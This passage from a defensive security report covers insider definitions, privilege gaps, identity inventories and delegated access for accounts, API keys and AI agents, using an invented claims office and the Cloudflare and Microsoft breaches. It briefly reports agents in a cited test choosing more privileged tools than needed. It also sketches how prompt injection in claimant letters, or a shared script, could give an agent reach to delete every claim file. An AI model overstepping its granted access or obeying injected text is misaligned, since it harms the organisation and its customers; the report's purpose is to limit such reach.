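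To find the people who could carry out a particular attack, an analyst pairs each resource with a way of using it, such as (chief executive's email, read), and combines the pairs that the attack requires. A thief who wants to take a copy of the email out of the building must be able to read it, and also needs a printer or desktop computer that he can both send data to and physically reach. Everyone who has all the necessary pairs forms a user group. In the 2010 example, all four system administrators can use the printers and desktops, but only the two senior ones can read the email, so the group starts with those two. The analyst must then add anyone who could get into their accounts.

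Some of these groups are easy to rank. The 2008 paper describes a company that writes software for recording who owns real estate and fears that someone will tamper with the code. Tom, a system administrator, has access to the backups and the servers. Judy, the company's president, has access only to the backups, and Angie, who cleans the machine room, has access only to the servers. Kolya, a developer in Moscow, has access to the servers and his own workstation. His wife Natalya has the same access because he works from home.

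Tom can reach everything Judy and Angie can, and more, so he is more of an insider than either. Kolya and Natalya are each more of an insider than Angie for the same reason. But Kolya and Judy cannot be ranked by access, because each can reach something the other cannot. Mathematicians call an ordering that can leave some pairs unranked a partial order.

A company that wants a full ranking has to decide what each combination of resources is worth. In the example, the managers give Tom's combination 75 points out of 100, Judy's 70, Kolya and Natalya's 60, and Angie's 50. Bishop and colleagues call their own scoring unrealistic, partly because it ignores the company's reputation and what the attacker would do with each resource.

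### Five holders of access in a claims office

An invented insurance claims office shows how the measurement works with numbers. The office has 200,000 claim files, and five holders of access can read all of them:

- A clerk is responsible for 400 claims, but the system lets her open every file.
- A contractor left after finishing a project, and nobody disabled his account.
- A backup account has to read every file in order to copy it, but it can also delete files.
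- An outside vendor reports the total value of claims each month. Its API key returns the full files.
- An AI agent helps the clerk with her 400 claims and works through her logged-in session.

| Holder (invented) | Intended access | Actual access | Policy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Read 400 files | Read 200,000 files | Read 199,600 files |
| Former contractor | None | Read 200,000 files | Read 200,000 files |
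| Backup account | Read 200,000 files | Read and delete 200,000 files | Delete 200,000 files |
| Vendor's API key | Read totals only | Read 200,000 full files | Read 200,000 full files |
| AI agent | Read 400 files | Read 200,000 files | Read 199,600 files |

The clerk needs 0.2 percent of the files she can open. Other reported gaps are also large. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of several cloud platforms, in which identities used only 1 percent of their permissions. It also cites a finding that 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more privileges than they needed. But figures on use can exaggerate the gap, because an account may need permission to restore lost files even if nobody has lost one for years.

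The office could close most of these gaps by disabling the contractor's account, removing the backup account's right to delete and letting the clerk open only the claims assigned to her. Her gap would then fall to zero files, but she could still open one of her 400 claims to sell the contents. The count leaves out her reasons for opening a file, so it misses the part of the gap that Mary's example was about.

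The vendor's gap is also awkward to count in files, because the key returns too much of each file. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels at which an organisation has to limit an agent's privileges, some of which also apply to other software. They include which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, the exact record or amount involved, and how much data comes back. The vendor's key is too broad at the last level. The paper also notes that specialists have not agreed on how to evaluate such limits.

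A plain count also treats reading a file and deleting it as equally serious. *Ajar* (2026), which measures how much unnecessary privilege the defences around AI agents allow, gives each unneeded action a weight. The weight is 1 for a reversible read or draft that affects only the user, 3 for a reversible action that affects a third party, and 9 for an irreversible action that affects only the user. The score is the total weight of the unneeded actions that the defence allows, divided by the total weight of all unneeded actions in the test.

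To adapt this to the claims office, suppose each holder might try to read and delete every file, with a weight of 1 for each read and 9 for each deletion. The clerk has 199,600 unneeded reads and 200,000 unneeded deletions, with a total weight of 1,999,600. The system allows her the reads but not the deletions, so her score is 199,600 divided by 1,999,600, or about 10 percent. The contractor's score is also 10 percent. The backup account's only unneeded actions are deletions, and the system allows all of them, so its score is 100 percent.

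The backup account stands out when the weights are applied, but hardly does in the file count. The weights are a matter of judgement, and an office that handles medical claims might weight reading more heavily, since nobody can undo a disclosure. *Ajar* also measures the share of necessary actions that get through, because a defence that blocked everything would score perfectly on excess privilege but be useless.

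### The clerk and the agent

Both calculations give the same result for the clerk and the AI agent. They need the same 400 files and can open the same 200,000, which leaves a gap of 199,600 for each. An analyst who thinks one of them is more dangerous needs evidence other than their access.

The agent may differ from the clerk in that its task exists in writing. Bishop and colleagues dropped purpose from the feasible policy because a computer could not determine it, a limitation they qualified with "as of this writing". A computer still cannot determine the clerk's reasons, but it can process the request the agent starts with, such as one for a list of claims more than 60 days old.

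The user's request matters because an agent can do many different jobs. *Sapien* (2026) gives the example of an agent that can send money. A payment is appropriate if the user asked for refunds but theft if the user asked for an inbox summary, so a fixed rule either permits the theft or prevents the refunds. *SkillScope* (2026), which studies agent skills, finds that an action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another, so it defines excess privilege relative to the user's request.

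*Contextual Agent Security* (2025) proposes generating a new policy for each purpose and context, then enforcing it deterministically, so that the same action under the same policy always gets the same decision. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for assigning permissions by job because nobody could reset an employee's permissions for every task, but that software can do this for an agent when it receives its work. The paper concludes that setting permissions by task is feasible but not yet ready to deploy.

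If 30 of the clerk's claims were more than 60 days old, the office could give the agent access to those 30 files and remove that access when the list was done. The agent would first need its own identity, because restricting the clerk's session would lock her out of her other claims. The agent's intended access for that task would be 30 files rather than 400, and its actual access could be limited to the same 30.

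This recovers only part of the purpose, because a typed request, like the teller's log, can be misleading. A clerk who wants to sell customers' details can ask the agent for an ordinary summary. *Sapien* also needs a language model to translate the request into a policy, and the translation may be wrong. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that someone could manipulate the request so that it asks for more than the user intended.

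Leaving broad access in place and hoping the agent uses little of it seems worse. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents, in over 30 percent of cases, chose a more privileged tool when a less privileged one would have been enough.

### When an outsider counts as an insider

Definition 1 allows a comparison between any two levels, including the configured policy and what is possible at run time, so people with no connection to the organisation can count as insiders. If a flaw in the claims office's web server lets a stranger run commands, he is an insider by this definition because he has no rights under the configured policy but many at run time.

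Bishop and colleagues accept such results in their case studies. A criminal who tricks a customer into revealing her bank password becomes an insider at the bank, because the bank cannot tell him apart from the customer. Someone who gets a keystroke recorder onto a company's computer is an insider too, even if he never enters the company's network himself.

The definition can also identify different people as insiders for the same event, depending on what they knew. In an example from 2008, Xander visits a website that exploits a flaw in his browser and gives Yasmin control of his account. If he did not know about the flaw, Yasmin is the insider, because she has gained rights at run time that the configuration did not give her. If he let it happen on purpose, he is an insider as well, because he used his browsing permission to do something the ideal policy forbids. The computer's records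 might be identical in both cases.

This differs greatly from the ordinary meaning of "insider", and it undermines a claim in the 2010 chapter. Bishop and colleagues maintain that their definition captures the usual ideas of trust and knowledge, since the organisation trusts an insider not to use the excess rights, and the insider must know about a right to use it. But nobody trusted the stranger who broke into the web server, and a backup program with a bug can delete 200,000 files without knowing anything.

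The chapter answers the general objection by saying that the distinction between insiders and outsiders "is not binary". Attackers have different amounts and kinds of access, and anyone who prefers two groups can draw a line where it suits them. The chapter even suggests that whether someone is an insider is in some sense irrelevant, because the same defences work against anyone with the same access.

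The reply is convincing for permissions, because cutting the clerk's account from 200,000 files to 400 limits the clerk, the agent in her session and a thief with her password equally. It is less convincing for incident response, because the office can question the clerk but has to find the thief first, and it needs to repair the web server no matter who broke in. A threat model can use the measurement without defining "insider" so broadly. It can reserve the term for those who have or had authorised access, and list software flaws and stolen passwords separately as ways for others to obtain that access.

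### Who is likely to attack

Bishop and colleagues use access to identify who could do harm. In 2008 they left motive to "non-technical investigation", but their 2010 chapter adds a second stage to estimate who is likely to do harm. It uses twelve psychological and social signs that a manager might notice in an employee. Human resources experts generally considered five of them the most serious: disgruntlement, trouble accepting feedback, poor control of anger, disengagement and disregard for authority.

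The evidence for the signs is modest. When the experts rated the risk from various combinations of signs from 0 to 10, they agreed only partly, with an R² of about 0.4 to 0.5 (where 1 is a perfect fit). Much of the research behind the signs comes from interviews with convicted offenders. Bishop and colleagues point out that no study had checked how common these traits are among employees generally, so many harmless people may have them too.

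In the claims office, the psychological stage works only for the clerk. The contractor has left, so no manager sees him any more. The backup account and the API key have no psychological state to assess. An AI agent might produce angry text, but there is no reason to assume that such text would predict sabotage as it might in a person. Bishop and colleagues mention that the subjects in their access model might include "autonomous agents", but they offer no version of the psychological stage for them, so an estimate for machines has to use other evidence.

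A second formal approach also depends on psychology. In *Applying the Isabelle Insider Framework to Airplane Security*, Kammüller and Kerber (2020) study insiders using Isabelle, a program for constructing and checking mathematical proofs. Their main case is the 2015 Germanwings crash, in which the copilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and brought the plane down, killing all 150 people on board.

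Kammüller and Kerber's model distinguishes an identity, which is a name, from the actor that the system's rules apply to. Kammüller and Alvarado (2021), in *Exploring rationality of self awareness in social networking*, describe this more simply as a mapping from identities to roles. Normally no two identities share a role, but an insider can share someone else's. If Eve is an insider who can impersonate the copilot, Charly, then Actor(Eve) = Actor(Charly), and Eve can do anything that the rules allow Charly to do. Under the safety policy, nobody outside the crew can operate the plane from the cockpit. Kammüller and Kerber use Isabelle to prove that this policy fails, because Eve shares the copilot's role even though she is not on the crew list.

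Bishop and colleagues measure how much excess access someone has, whereas the Isabelle framework can establish whether an impersonator can cause one particular kind of harm. Its Actor mapping suits the AI agent in the claims office well because the agent works through the clerk's session. Actor(agent) therefore equals Actor(clerk), and the system applies the same rules to both.

The conditions for becoming an insider do not fit the agent. Kammüller and Kerber assume that Eve has reached a psychological "tipping point" and leave it to psychologists to decide when a real person has. Kammüller and Alvarado add a second route for people who do harm without meaning to, but it also depends on a state of mind, that of a contented user who wants approval and doesn't notice the risk. The agent shares the clerk's role from the moment she starts it, though neither has reached a tipping point.

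## Listing the accounts, keys and agents that hold access

The invented claims office could measure its policy gaps because it already knew about all five holders of access. A real organisation has to find the holders first, and its inventory has to draw on several systems. Employees appear on the payroll, but an API key may appear only on a settings page that nobody has opened for years, and an agent working in a clerk's session has no account of its own.

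### Where to look

The analyst starts with the identity directory, where administrators create and disable accounts. In the claims office, it would contain the accounts of the clerk and the former contractor, along with the backup account. The analyst exports every account and separates the ones people use from the ones programs use. Names are only a rough guide, because an old service account can have a name that looks like an employee's.

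Cloud platforms keep their own lists of roles, which are sets of permissions that a person or program can take on. A workload identity usually gets its access through a role. The analyst records each role's permissions and every person or program that can use the role.

Many organisations keep keys and passwords in a secret store, a protected database from which programs fetch credentials. Developers also paste credentials directly into code, and the store has no record of those copies. The analyst has to search the code repositories for them, including old versions of files, because a key deleted from the current version remains in the history.

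Leaked keys can keep working for years. Aembit's *OWASP’s Top Security Risks for Non-Human Identities and How to Address Them* cites a 2026 report in which GitGuardian counted nearly 29 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025. Of the secrets exposed there in 2022, 64 percent still worked in early 2026. GitGuardian sells tools for finding secrets, and independent measurements for these years are scarce. GitGuardian's totals are also hard to reconcile. The 2026 report gives an increase of 34 percent, which implies about 21.6 million secrets in 2024, but Identra's *What is the OWASP Non-Human Identity Top 10?* gives the 2024 count from GitGuardian's previous report as 23.8 million.

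The share of working secrets was lower in an earlier count of packages on PyPI, a public library of Python code. In 2023, researchers found 3,938 unique secrets there, and 768 of them, about 20 percent, were still valid, according to NHI Mgmt Group's *OWASP Top 10 2025 shifts NHI and supply chain risk*. The claims office can't work out from either percentage how many of its own keys have leaked, but both are good reasons to search.

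Connected third-party applications are easy to overlook because employees often approve them without involving the IT department. Email and office software usually has a page that lists these approvals, each of which may have given an outside company a token. The claims system should have a similar page for the API keys it has issued, including the vendor's.

The last place to look is any platform where employees build or run AI agents. The analyst lists each agent's tools, the credentials those tools use and its standing instructions. An agent that an employee installs on a laptop may not appear on any platform, so the analyst also has to check installed software and ask people what they use.

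### What to record

Each entry needs a responsible person, a purpose, the rights the identity has, the lifetime of its credential, the date of its last use, and the people who can change its code or instructions. The claims office's inventory might look like this:

| Field (invented entries) | Clerk | Former contractor | Backup account | Vendor's API key | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible person | Claims manager | Nobody | Nobody | Finance manager | The clerk |
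| Purpose | Handle 400 claims | None since the project ended | Copy all files nightly | Report monthly totals | Help with the clerk's 400 claims |
| Rights | Read 200,000 files | Read 200,000 files | Read and delete 200,000 files | Read 200,000 full files | Read 200,000 files |
| Credential lifetime | Password changes yearly | No expiry | No expiry | No expiry | Ends with the clerk's session |
| Last use | Today | 14 months ago | Last night | First of the month | Unknown, since the log names only the clerk |
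| Who can change its code or instructions | Not applicable | Not applicable | System administrator | Vendor's programmers | The clerk and the agent's supplier |

The policy gap is the difference between what each account, key or agent is for and what its rights allow. The last-use date should come from login records, because people don't reliably remember what is still running.

The final field matters more for software than for people. Whoever can edit the backup program can make it delete files, even if their own account can't delete anything. For an AI agent, the analyst should also note where the text the agent reads comes from, because that text could contain a prompt injection.

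### Finding what the first pass missed

A second search should start from the resources. For the claim files, the analyst lists every identity that is allowed to open them or has opened them recently, and looks for any that the first search didn't find. The analyst should check test systems and retired projects in the same way.

Comparing the two searches also gives a rough estimate of how many identities both missed. Suppose the claims office finds 40 machine identities in its directories and 30 in its access records, with 24 on both lists. The directory search therefore found 24 of the 30 identities in the access records, or 80 percent. If the searches were independent, it would also have found about 80 percent of all machine identities, so the total would be about 40 divided by 0.8, or 50. The office has found 46 distinct identities, so about four are still missing. Ecologists use the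 same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The real number is probably higher, because an identity missing from one list, perhaps because it has never been used, is often missing from the other as well.

Published ratios of machine to human identities disagree, so they are a poor basis for estimating the total. Identra cites a 2025 survey by CyberArk, an identity-security vendor, that found 82 machine identities for every human one in the organisations surveyed. GitGuardian's *OWASP Top 10 Non-Human Identity Risks* gives 100 to 1 in its summary without explaining there what it counted. An article for small businesses, *Understanding OWASP’s Top 10 List of Non-Human Identity (NHI) Critical Risks*, gives 10 to 50 times and cites only "recent analyses".

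The ratio of machine identities to employees depends on what counts as an identity. Suppose the claims office has 50 employees and 50 programs, and each program receives a new token every hour. The ratio is 1 to 1 if the office counts programs, but 24 to 1 if it counts the tokens issued in a day.

Even an accurate ratio would be a poor measure of risk. If an administrator replaces one powerful account shared by ten programs with a separate account for each, with fewer rights, the ratio rises even though the programs can do less harm. A risk estimate should instead use the organisation's own list and the rights recorded on it.

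### What US agencies have to do

Since May 2019, US federal agencies have had to make the digital identities of devices, software robots and AI "distinguishable, auditable, and consistently managed". This requirement comes from *Enabling Mission Delivery through Improved Identity, Credential, and Access Management* (Vought, 2019), a White House budget office memorandum usually known as M-19-17. Agencies must also have ways to issue, update and revoke these systems' credentials. The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems, so it doesn't cover the classified defence networks on which AI models now run.

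The policy still appears to be in force. In February 2026, Digital.gov's page *M-19-17 Enabling Mission Delivery through Improved Identity, Credential, and Access Management* still presented it as federal identity policy.

M-19-17 leaves the details to the agencies. The General Services Administration's *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* (2021), last revised in April 2025, offers a procedure but warns readers not to treat it as official policy. A "digital worker" is software that does a task much as a human user would and makes its own decisions, using AI or another method. The claims office's agent would qualify if a federal agency ran it. The backup program follows fixed code, so it would not qualify, even though its account has the most dangerous excess rights in the office.

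The playbook gives each digital worker two responsible people. The sponsor, who must be a federal employee, answers for its compliance and decides who may have access to it. The custodian, who can be a contractor, runs it day to day and changes its passwords. Both must reconfirm their responsibility every year, or every six months if the digital worker is in the highest impact category.

The custodian's access must also be at "a comparable level" to the digital worker's. In the claims office, this would mean finding someone who can already read all 200,000 files, or giving someone that access. It would be better to narrow the agent's rights before appointing a custodian.

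The impact category comes from adding up scores for six factors. A total of up to 35 is low, 36 to 55 is moderate, 56 to 90 is high, and anything above that is critical. The claims agent's score depends on how closely the clerk supervises it:

| Factor | Clerk watches and approves each action | Agent works alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human attendance | 0 | 10 |
| Most sensitive data it can access (personal information) | 55 | 55 |
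| Network access (internal only) | 5 | 5 |
| Effect of its output (ordinary internal work) | 5 | 5 |
| Account privileges (standard account) | 10 | 10 |
| Acting on its own conclusions | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | **80 (high)** | **95 (critical)** |

Leaving the agent unsupervised therefore cuts the time between confirmations from a year to six months, even though its access is the same. The policy gap does not reflect this difference in supervision.

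However, the score hardly reflects how much data the agent can read. Personal information adds 55 points whether the agent can open 400 files or 200,000, so closing the agent's entire policy gap would leave its total unchanged. Since the lowest score for output is 5, any digital worker that handles personal information scores at least 60 and falls in the high category. An organisation therefore needs to measure the policy gap as well as the score.

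The playbook also lets agencies decide that low-impact digital workers need no identity of their own. That saves paperwork, but the inventory should still list them, because they can become high-impact when someone connects them to another database.

### What the payment card industry requires

Organisations that handle payment card data must follow the PCI DSS rules. The current version, 4.0.1, dates from June 2024, and its predecessor expired at the end of that year (PCI Security Standards Council, *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1*). The council asked for comments on version 4.0.1 in June and July 2026 and was still publishing guidance for it that July (Malone, 2026, *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*).

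The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Glossary of Terms, Abbreviations, and Acronyms* (2025) calls service accounts "application and system accounts" and describes them as usually having elevated privileges. Its *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) limits these accounts to the access their system or application needs to work. Managers must review that access, correct anything inappropriate and confirm that the rest is still justified. These rules became mandatory after 31 March 2025.

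Organisations must review people's accounts, including those of outside vendors, at least every six months. For system and application accounts, each organisation sets its own interval through a risk analysis. This is surprising, because the same standard describes system accounts as inherently riskier than user accounts. The flexibility may help a company with thousands of similar accounts, but it also lets a company choose a very long interval and justify it in the written analysis.

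The standard also requires organisations to prevent interactive login, which means a person logging in to a program's account, except in unusual circumstances. In those cases, a manager must approve the login, and the organisation must be able to trace every action to an individual. Developers may not write the passwords of accounts that allow such logins into scripts or source code.

*PCI DSS 4.0.1 and identity security compliance*, by the access-control software vendor Delinea, interprets the rules for system accounts as covering AI agents. This seems right for an agent with its own account. But the claims office's agent uses the clerk's account, so a reviewer would see a single user account and might never learn that an agent was using it. Listing the agent separately in the inventory would prevent this.

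### The OWASP list as a check

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a software-security foundation, published a list of the ten main risks of non-human identities in January 2025. According to Identra, OWASP ranked the risks by how easy they are to exploit, how common, how hard to detect and how harmful they are. The list is useful for checking whether an inventory records enough. The headings in the table appear in English in *OWASP Non-Human Identities Top 10 ja*, an unofficial Japanese translation.

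| OWASP risk | What the inventory should show |
|---|---|
| 1. Improper offboarding | Responsible person, purpose and last use |
| 2. Secret leakage | Every place that holds a copy of the credential |
| 3. Vulnerable third-party identity | Any outside company that has the credential |
| 4. Insecure authentication | How the identity logs in |
| 5. Overprivileged identity | Rights compared with purpose |
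| 6. Insecure cloud deployment configurations | Who can change the code and its deployment settings |
| 7. Long-lived secrets | Credential lifetime |
| 8. Environment isolation | Whether it belongs to a test or a live system, and which systems it can enter |
| 9. Reuse of an identity | Every program that uses it |
| 10. Human use of a non-human identity | Whether people can log in with it, and who has |

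The six fields in the claims office's table cover only about half of the list. They don't record where copies of a credential are, who shares it, or whether it belongs to a test system. An analyst who has time to add only two fields should probably choose the environment and the complete list of users, since both are easy to record and hard to reconstruct during an incident.

Resilient Cyber's *OWASP NHI Top 10* notes that OWASP justified the list partly by citing recent breaches, including one at Microsoft and one at Okta, which manages logins for other businesses. The Okta breach led to another at the internet company Cloudflare.

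### Cloudflare's four credentials

In October 2023, an intruder in Okta's systems obtained a set of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare meant to rotate them all, replacing each credential so that the old one stopped working. In *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas admit that the company missed one service token and three service accounts, out of thousands, because staff mistakenly believed they were unused.

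One of the missed accounts belonged to an outside planning application, Smartsheet, and had administrator rights over Cloudflare's bug database. On 15 November, the intruder used the token to get through Cloudflare's gateway and then logged in with the Smartsheet account. The intruder searched the company wiki for words such as "secret" and "token", and created a user account that looked like an ordinary employee's to keep access if the Smartsheet account was closed. The intruder later copied 76 code repositories to a server inside the company. Cloudflare could not tell whether the intruder had then sent them outside the company, and treated them as stolen.

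On 23 November, the intruder added the Smartsheet account to an administrator group. This set off an automated alert, and Cloudflare disabled the account 35 minutes later. Cloudflare found no sign that the intruder had reached customer data. It also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate separately, and CrowdStrike found no activity that Cloudflare had missed. Even so, Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 credentials and examined 4,893 systems.

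A date of last use in the inventory, taken from login records, could have shown staff that the accounts were active. But leaving the credentials out of the rotation would have been unsafe even if the accounts had been idle, because a thief can use an idle account's credential just as well. *Cloudflare Hacked Following Okta Compromise*, a vendor's post on the Cloud Security Alliance's site, reports that on average 51 percent of an organisation's third-party integrations were inactive in 2023, and that security teams usually assume these pose no risk. A credential that has gone unused for a long time is a candidate for removal, but it still needs rotating until it is removed.

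Cloudflare's clean-up also gives examples of places to check in a second search. Staff searched bug reports and source code for credentials, looked for unused employee accounts that were still active, and deleted recordings of browser traffic from the wiki in case they contained tokens.

### Microsoft's test application

Microsoft (2024) disclosed in January that a Russian state group it calls Midnight Blizzard had read some of its corporate email, including messages of senior leaders, cybersecurity staff and legal staff. The group seemed at first to be looking for what Microsoft knew about it.

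The break-in began in late November 2023 with an old account in a test environment. The group got in with a password spray, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024), the account had no multifactor authentication, so a correct password was enough to log in.

The group then found and took over an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. The application used OAuth, a standard that lets software reach data with a token instead of a user's password. The attackers created more applications and a new user account to approve them. They used the old test application to give the new applications a role that allows access to mailboxes.

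Listing the application's rights next to its purpose would have exposed this problem, because a test application has no obvious need for elevated access to the corporate environment. This would have worked only if the inventory included test systems, which many people would leave out as unimportant. The entry would not have revealed that the test account lacked a second login check. Microsoft now advises other organisations to audit the privileges of all their identities, and to look especially closely at privileges that belong to an identity that is unknown, no longer in use, or has a purpose that doesn't justify them.

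### Signs of a bad inventory

An inventory with thousands of entries can still be of little use. One warning sign is an entry whose owner is missing, has left or is only a team mailbox. The analyst can check for this by writing to every listed owner to ask whether the access is still necessary. If an account that runs backups gets no reply, it could probably start deleting files without anyone noticing.

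Missing last-use dates are another sign, whether the system doesn't record them or nobody has looked. The Digital Worker Identity Playbook lists 18 data fields, including the dates of ethics and bias reviews, but none for last use, so an agency could complete every field and still make Cloudflare's mistake.

Shared credentials do the most damage to the list because they make its other fields unreliable. Suppose the claims office's backup account also runs a reporting program, and two administrators use its password for repairs. The account's last use will always be recent, even if the backups stopped months ago. Its rights have to cover all these jobs, so no one can tell which job needs which right. If the password leaks, the office may hesitate to change it because nobody knows what will stop working.

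## Tracing delegated and inherited access

The claims office's inventory records each identity's rights separately, but an identity can often do more than its entry lists, for example by editing a program that has wider rights. An identity's reach is everything it can affect, directly or through other identities it can use or influence.

### Calculating reach

To find an identity's reach, the analyst draws a graph with a point for each identity. An arrow runs from one identity to another if the first can control the second in any of three ways:

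| Arrow | Example (invented) |
|---|---|
| Can act as | The AI agent works in the clerk's logged-in session |
| Can read the credential of | The finance manager keeps the vendor's API key in a spreadsheet |
| Can change the code or instructions of | The agent's supplier can rewrite its standing instructions |

Both delegated and inherited access usually appear as "can act as" arrows, because the result is the same whether or not anyone granted the access on purpose.

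Many of the arrows come from the inventory's last field, which lists who can change an identity's code or instructions. For the backup account, the office listed only the system administrator. Suppose this entry is incomplete. Before copying the files each night, the backup account runs a short script that deletes temporary files. The script is in a shared folder where the clerk can edit it, and so can the agent, because it works in her session.

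The analyst starts with the agent and adds every identity that an arrow from the agent points to. The analyst then follows the arrows from those identities, and repeats this step until it adds no new ones.

| Round | Identity added | Rights added |
|---|---|---|
| Start | AI agent | None of its own |
| 1 | Clerk, through her session | Read 200,000 files |
| 2 | Backup account, through the script | Delete 200,000 files |
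| 3 | None | None |

Let G(t) be the rights that identity t has in its own name, and let R₀ contain only the starting identity s. Each set Rₙ₊₁ contains everything in Rₙ, plus every identity that a member of Rₙ can control. The analyst stops when Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ. The reach of s is the union of G(t) over the identities in the final set. The process ends because the number of identities is finite and every round except the last adds at least one.

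The agent's policy gap now includes 200,000 deletions as well as 199,600 reads. With the weights from *Ajar*, its score for excess privilege rises from about 10 percent to 100 percent, the same as the backup account's. The clerk's score rises in the same way.

The analyst should repeat the calculation from other starting points, including people and companies outside the office:

| Starting point | Own rights | Reach | Reach if the clerk cannot edit the script |
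|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | None | Read and delete 200,000 files | Read 200,000 files |
| Clerk | Read 200,000 files | Read and delete 200,000 files | Read 200,000 files |
| Agent's supplier | None | Read and delete 200,000 files | Read 200,000 files |

The agent's supplier has no account at the office, yet it could delete every claim file by changing the agent's instructions. Making one script read-only would stop the supplier, the agent and the clerk from deleting all the files. Giving the agent a separate, narrow account would limit the agent and its supplier, but the clerk could still delete everything.

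The analyst will discover some arrows only during the calculation. An identity that can read all the claim files might find a password that somebody pasted into one of them, so the analyst should check what each newly reached identity can read. If an action requires two people, such as two managers approving a deletion, the arrow should count only when both are in the set.

Anyone who can give the agent text to read may also be able to change its instructions through prompt injection. This works only some of the time, so the analyst can draw these arrows as dotted lines, including one to the agent from every claimant who sends in a letter.

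Reach describes what is possible, even if it is unlikely. The script runs only at night, so the administrator might notice a change before then. In a large organisation, the calculation may also show that almost everyone can reach almost everything, which is alarming but not much help in deciding what to fix. It is then more useful to count the steps to the most valuable resources and look for arrows that many paths share. BloodHound, a free tool released in 2016 and used by both attackers and defenders, draws such graphs for Active Directory, Microsoft's widely used identity directory.

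### Whose name goes in the log

If someone deletes the claim files, investigators will want to know which identity was responsible. That depends on how the agent uses the clerk's access.

With impersonation, the agent presents the clerk's credential, or a token that looks the same to the claims system, and the log shows that the clerk opened file 812. With delegation, the agent presents a token that identifies both of them, and the log shows that the agent opened file 812 on the clerk's behalf. The claims office currently uses impersonation, which is why its inventory had no date for the agent's last use. If the log shows that the clerk opened 300 files in two minutes, her manager may guess that software did it but can't confirm that from the log.

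The usual technical method for delegation is *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard better known as RFC 8693. It extends OAuth to allow both impersonation and delegation. Impersonation is simpler and works with older systems that can record only one user.

In a delegation, the agent starts with two tokens. The "subject token" represents the clerk, and the "actor token" represents the agent. The agent sends both to an authorization server, the system that issues tokens, and names the service it wants to use, in this case the claims system. The server checks the tokens and its own rules about who may act for whom, then issues a new token for that service. If the agent sends only the clerk's token, the result is normally impersonation.

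The new token contains several claims, which here means pieces of information that the server has signed. The "sub" claim identifies the clerk and the "act" claim identifies the agent. If the agent then passes part of the work to a letter-writing service, that service can make its own exchange and get a token like this one:

```
{
  "sub": "clerk",
  "act": {
    "sub": "letter-service",
    "act": { "sub": "claims-agent" }
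  }
}
```

A token's outermost "act" claim identifies the current actor, and earlier actors are nested inside it, with the earliest one deepest. RFC 8693 requires the system receiving the token to base its access decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. The earlier actors are listed for information only.

This keeps the decision simple, but it can make a restriction on an earlier actor ineffective. Suppose the office lets the clerk and the letter service read medical claims but forbids the agent from reading them. The agent asks the letter service to send a claimant a letter that includes details from a medical file. The claims system checks only the clerk and the letter service, and supplies the file because both have permission. The authorization server could have prevented this by giving the letter service a narrower token when the request came from the agent.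 But the standard leaves such rules to whoever runs the server, so an organisation can follow the standard and still have this problem.

### Hardy's compiler

The letter service in this example is a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority to do something its caller has no right to do. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

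Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept statistics on its own use there. The same directory held Tymshare's billing records. Customers could also give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output, and one customer gave the name of the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write in that directory and let it overwrite the billing records.

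The customer could not have changed the file directly. No one had stolen a password, and every permission check worked correctly. Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and could not specify which it was using for a particular file. He favoured capabilities, which combine a reference to a file with permission to use it. With capabilities, the customer would have had to supply one for the output file, and he had none for the billing records.

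An AI agent can easily end up in the compiler's position. Suppose the claims office stops the agent from using the clerk's session, gives it an account that can read all 200,000 files, and lets all employees use it. An employee who may open only 400 files can ask the agent for any of the others. The log correctly shows both identities, so an investigator can reconstruct what happened, but the employee has still read a file she should not have seen.

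### Combining three limits

A safer rule is to allow an action only if it is within the user's rights, the agent's ceiling and the scope of the task. The ceiling is the most that the agent may do for anyone. If U, A and T are these three sets of permitted actions, the agent may do only what is in all of them:

Allowed = U ∩ A ∩ T

Suppose the office has reduced the clerk's account to her own 400 claims. The agent's ceiling lets it read the office's 150,000 non-medical claims but change nothing. Thirty of the clerk's claims are more than 60 days old, and four of those are medical. If she asks the agent for a list of the 30, it may read only the 26 that are not medical.

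The clerk's limit matters if the task scope fails, perhaps because software translated her request too broadly. The agent could then read no more than 400 files with her limit in place, but up to 150,000 if her account could open all 200,000. If the task scope works, the result is 26 in either case.

Hardy's example shows why the rule is hard to apply strictly. The compiler needed to write its statistics, which no customer had the right to do. If Tymshare had limited the compiler to its customers' rights, the billing records would have been safe, but it could not have written the statistics. The program has to separate what it does for a user from its own housekeeping and apply the rule only to what it does for the user. This is easier for a compiler than for an agent that chooses its own steps.

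Some tasks also have no obvious user. An agent might start on a schedule at midnight, or answer questions in a chat that five employees with different rights can read. If the agent uses the rights of the person who asked, its answer may reveal a file that the other four aren't allowed to read. Limiting it to the rights that all five share may leave it unable to read any files.

In other cases, an employee should be able to get an answer without seeing the records behind it. A clerk who is allowed to open only 400 claims may reasonably want the average payment across all claims. The office could provide a separate tool that returns only the average, but it would have to build such a tool for each exception.

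The rule also depends on which permissions the service holding the data offers. If an outside service offers only one, such as reading every customer record, the office can write a narrower limit but cannot make the service enforce it.

### The Drift tokens

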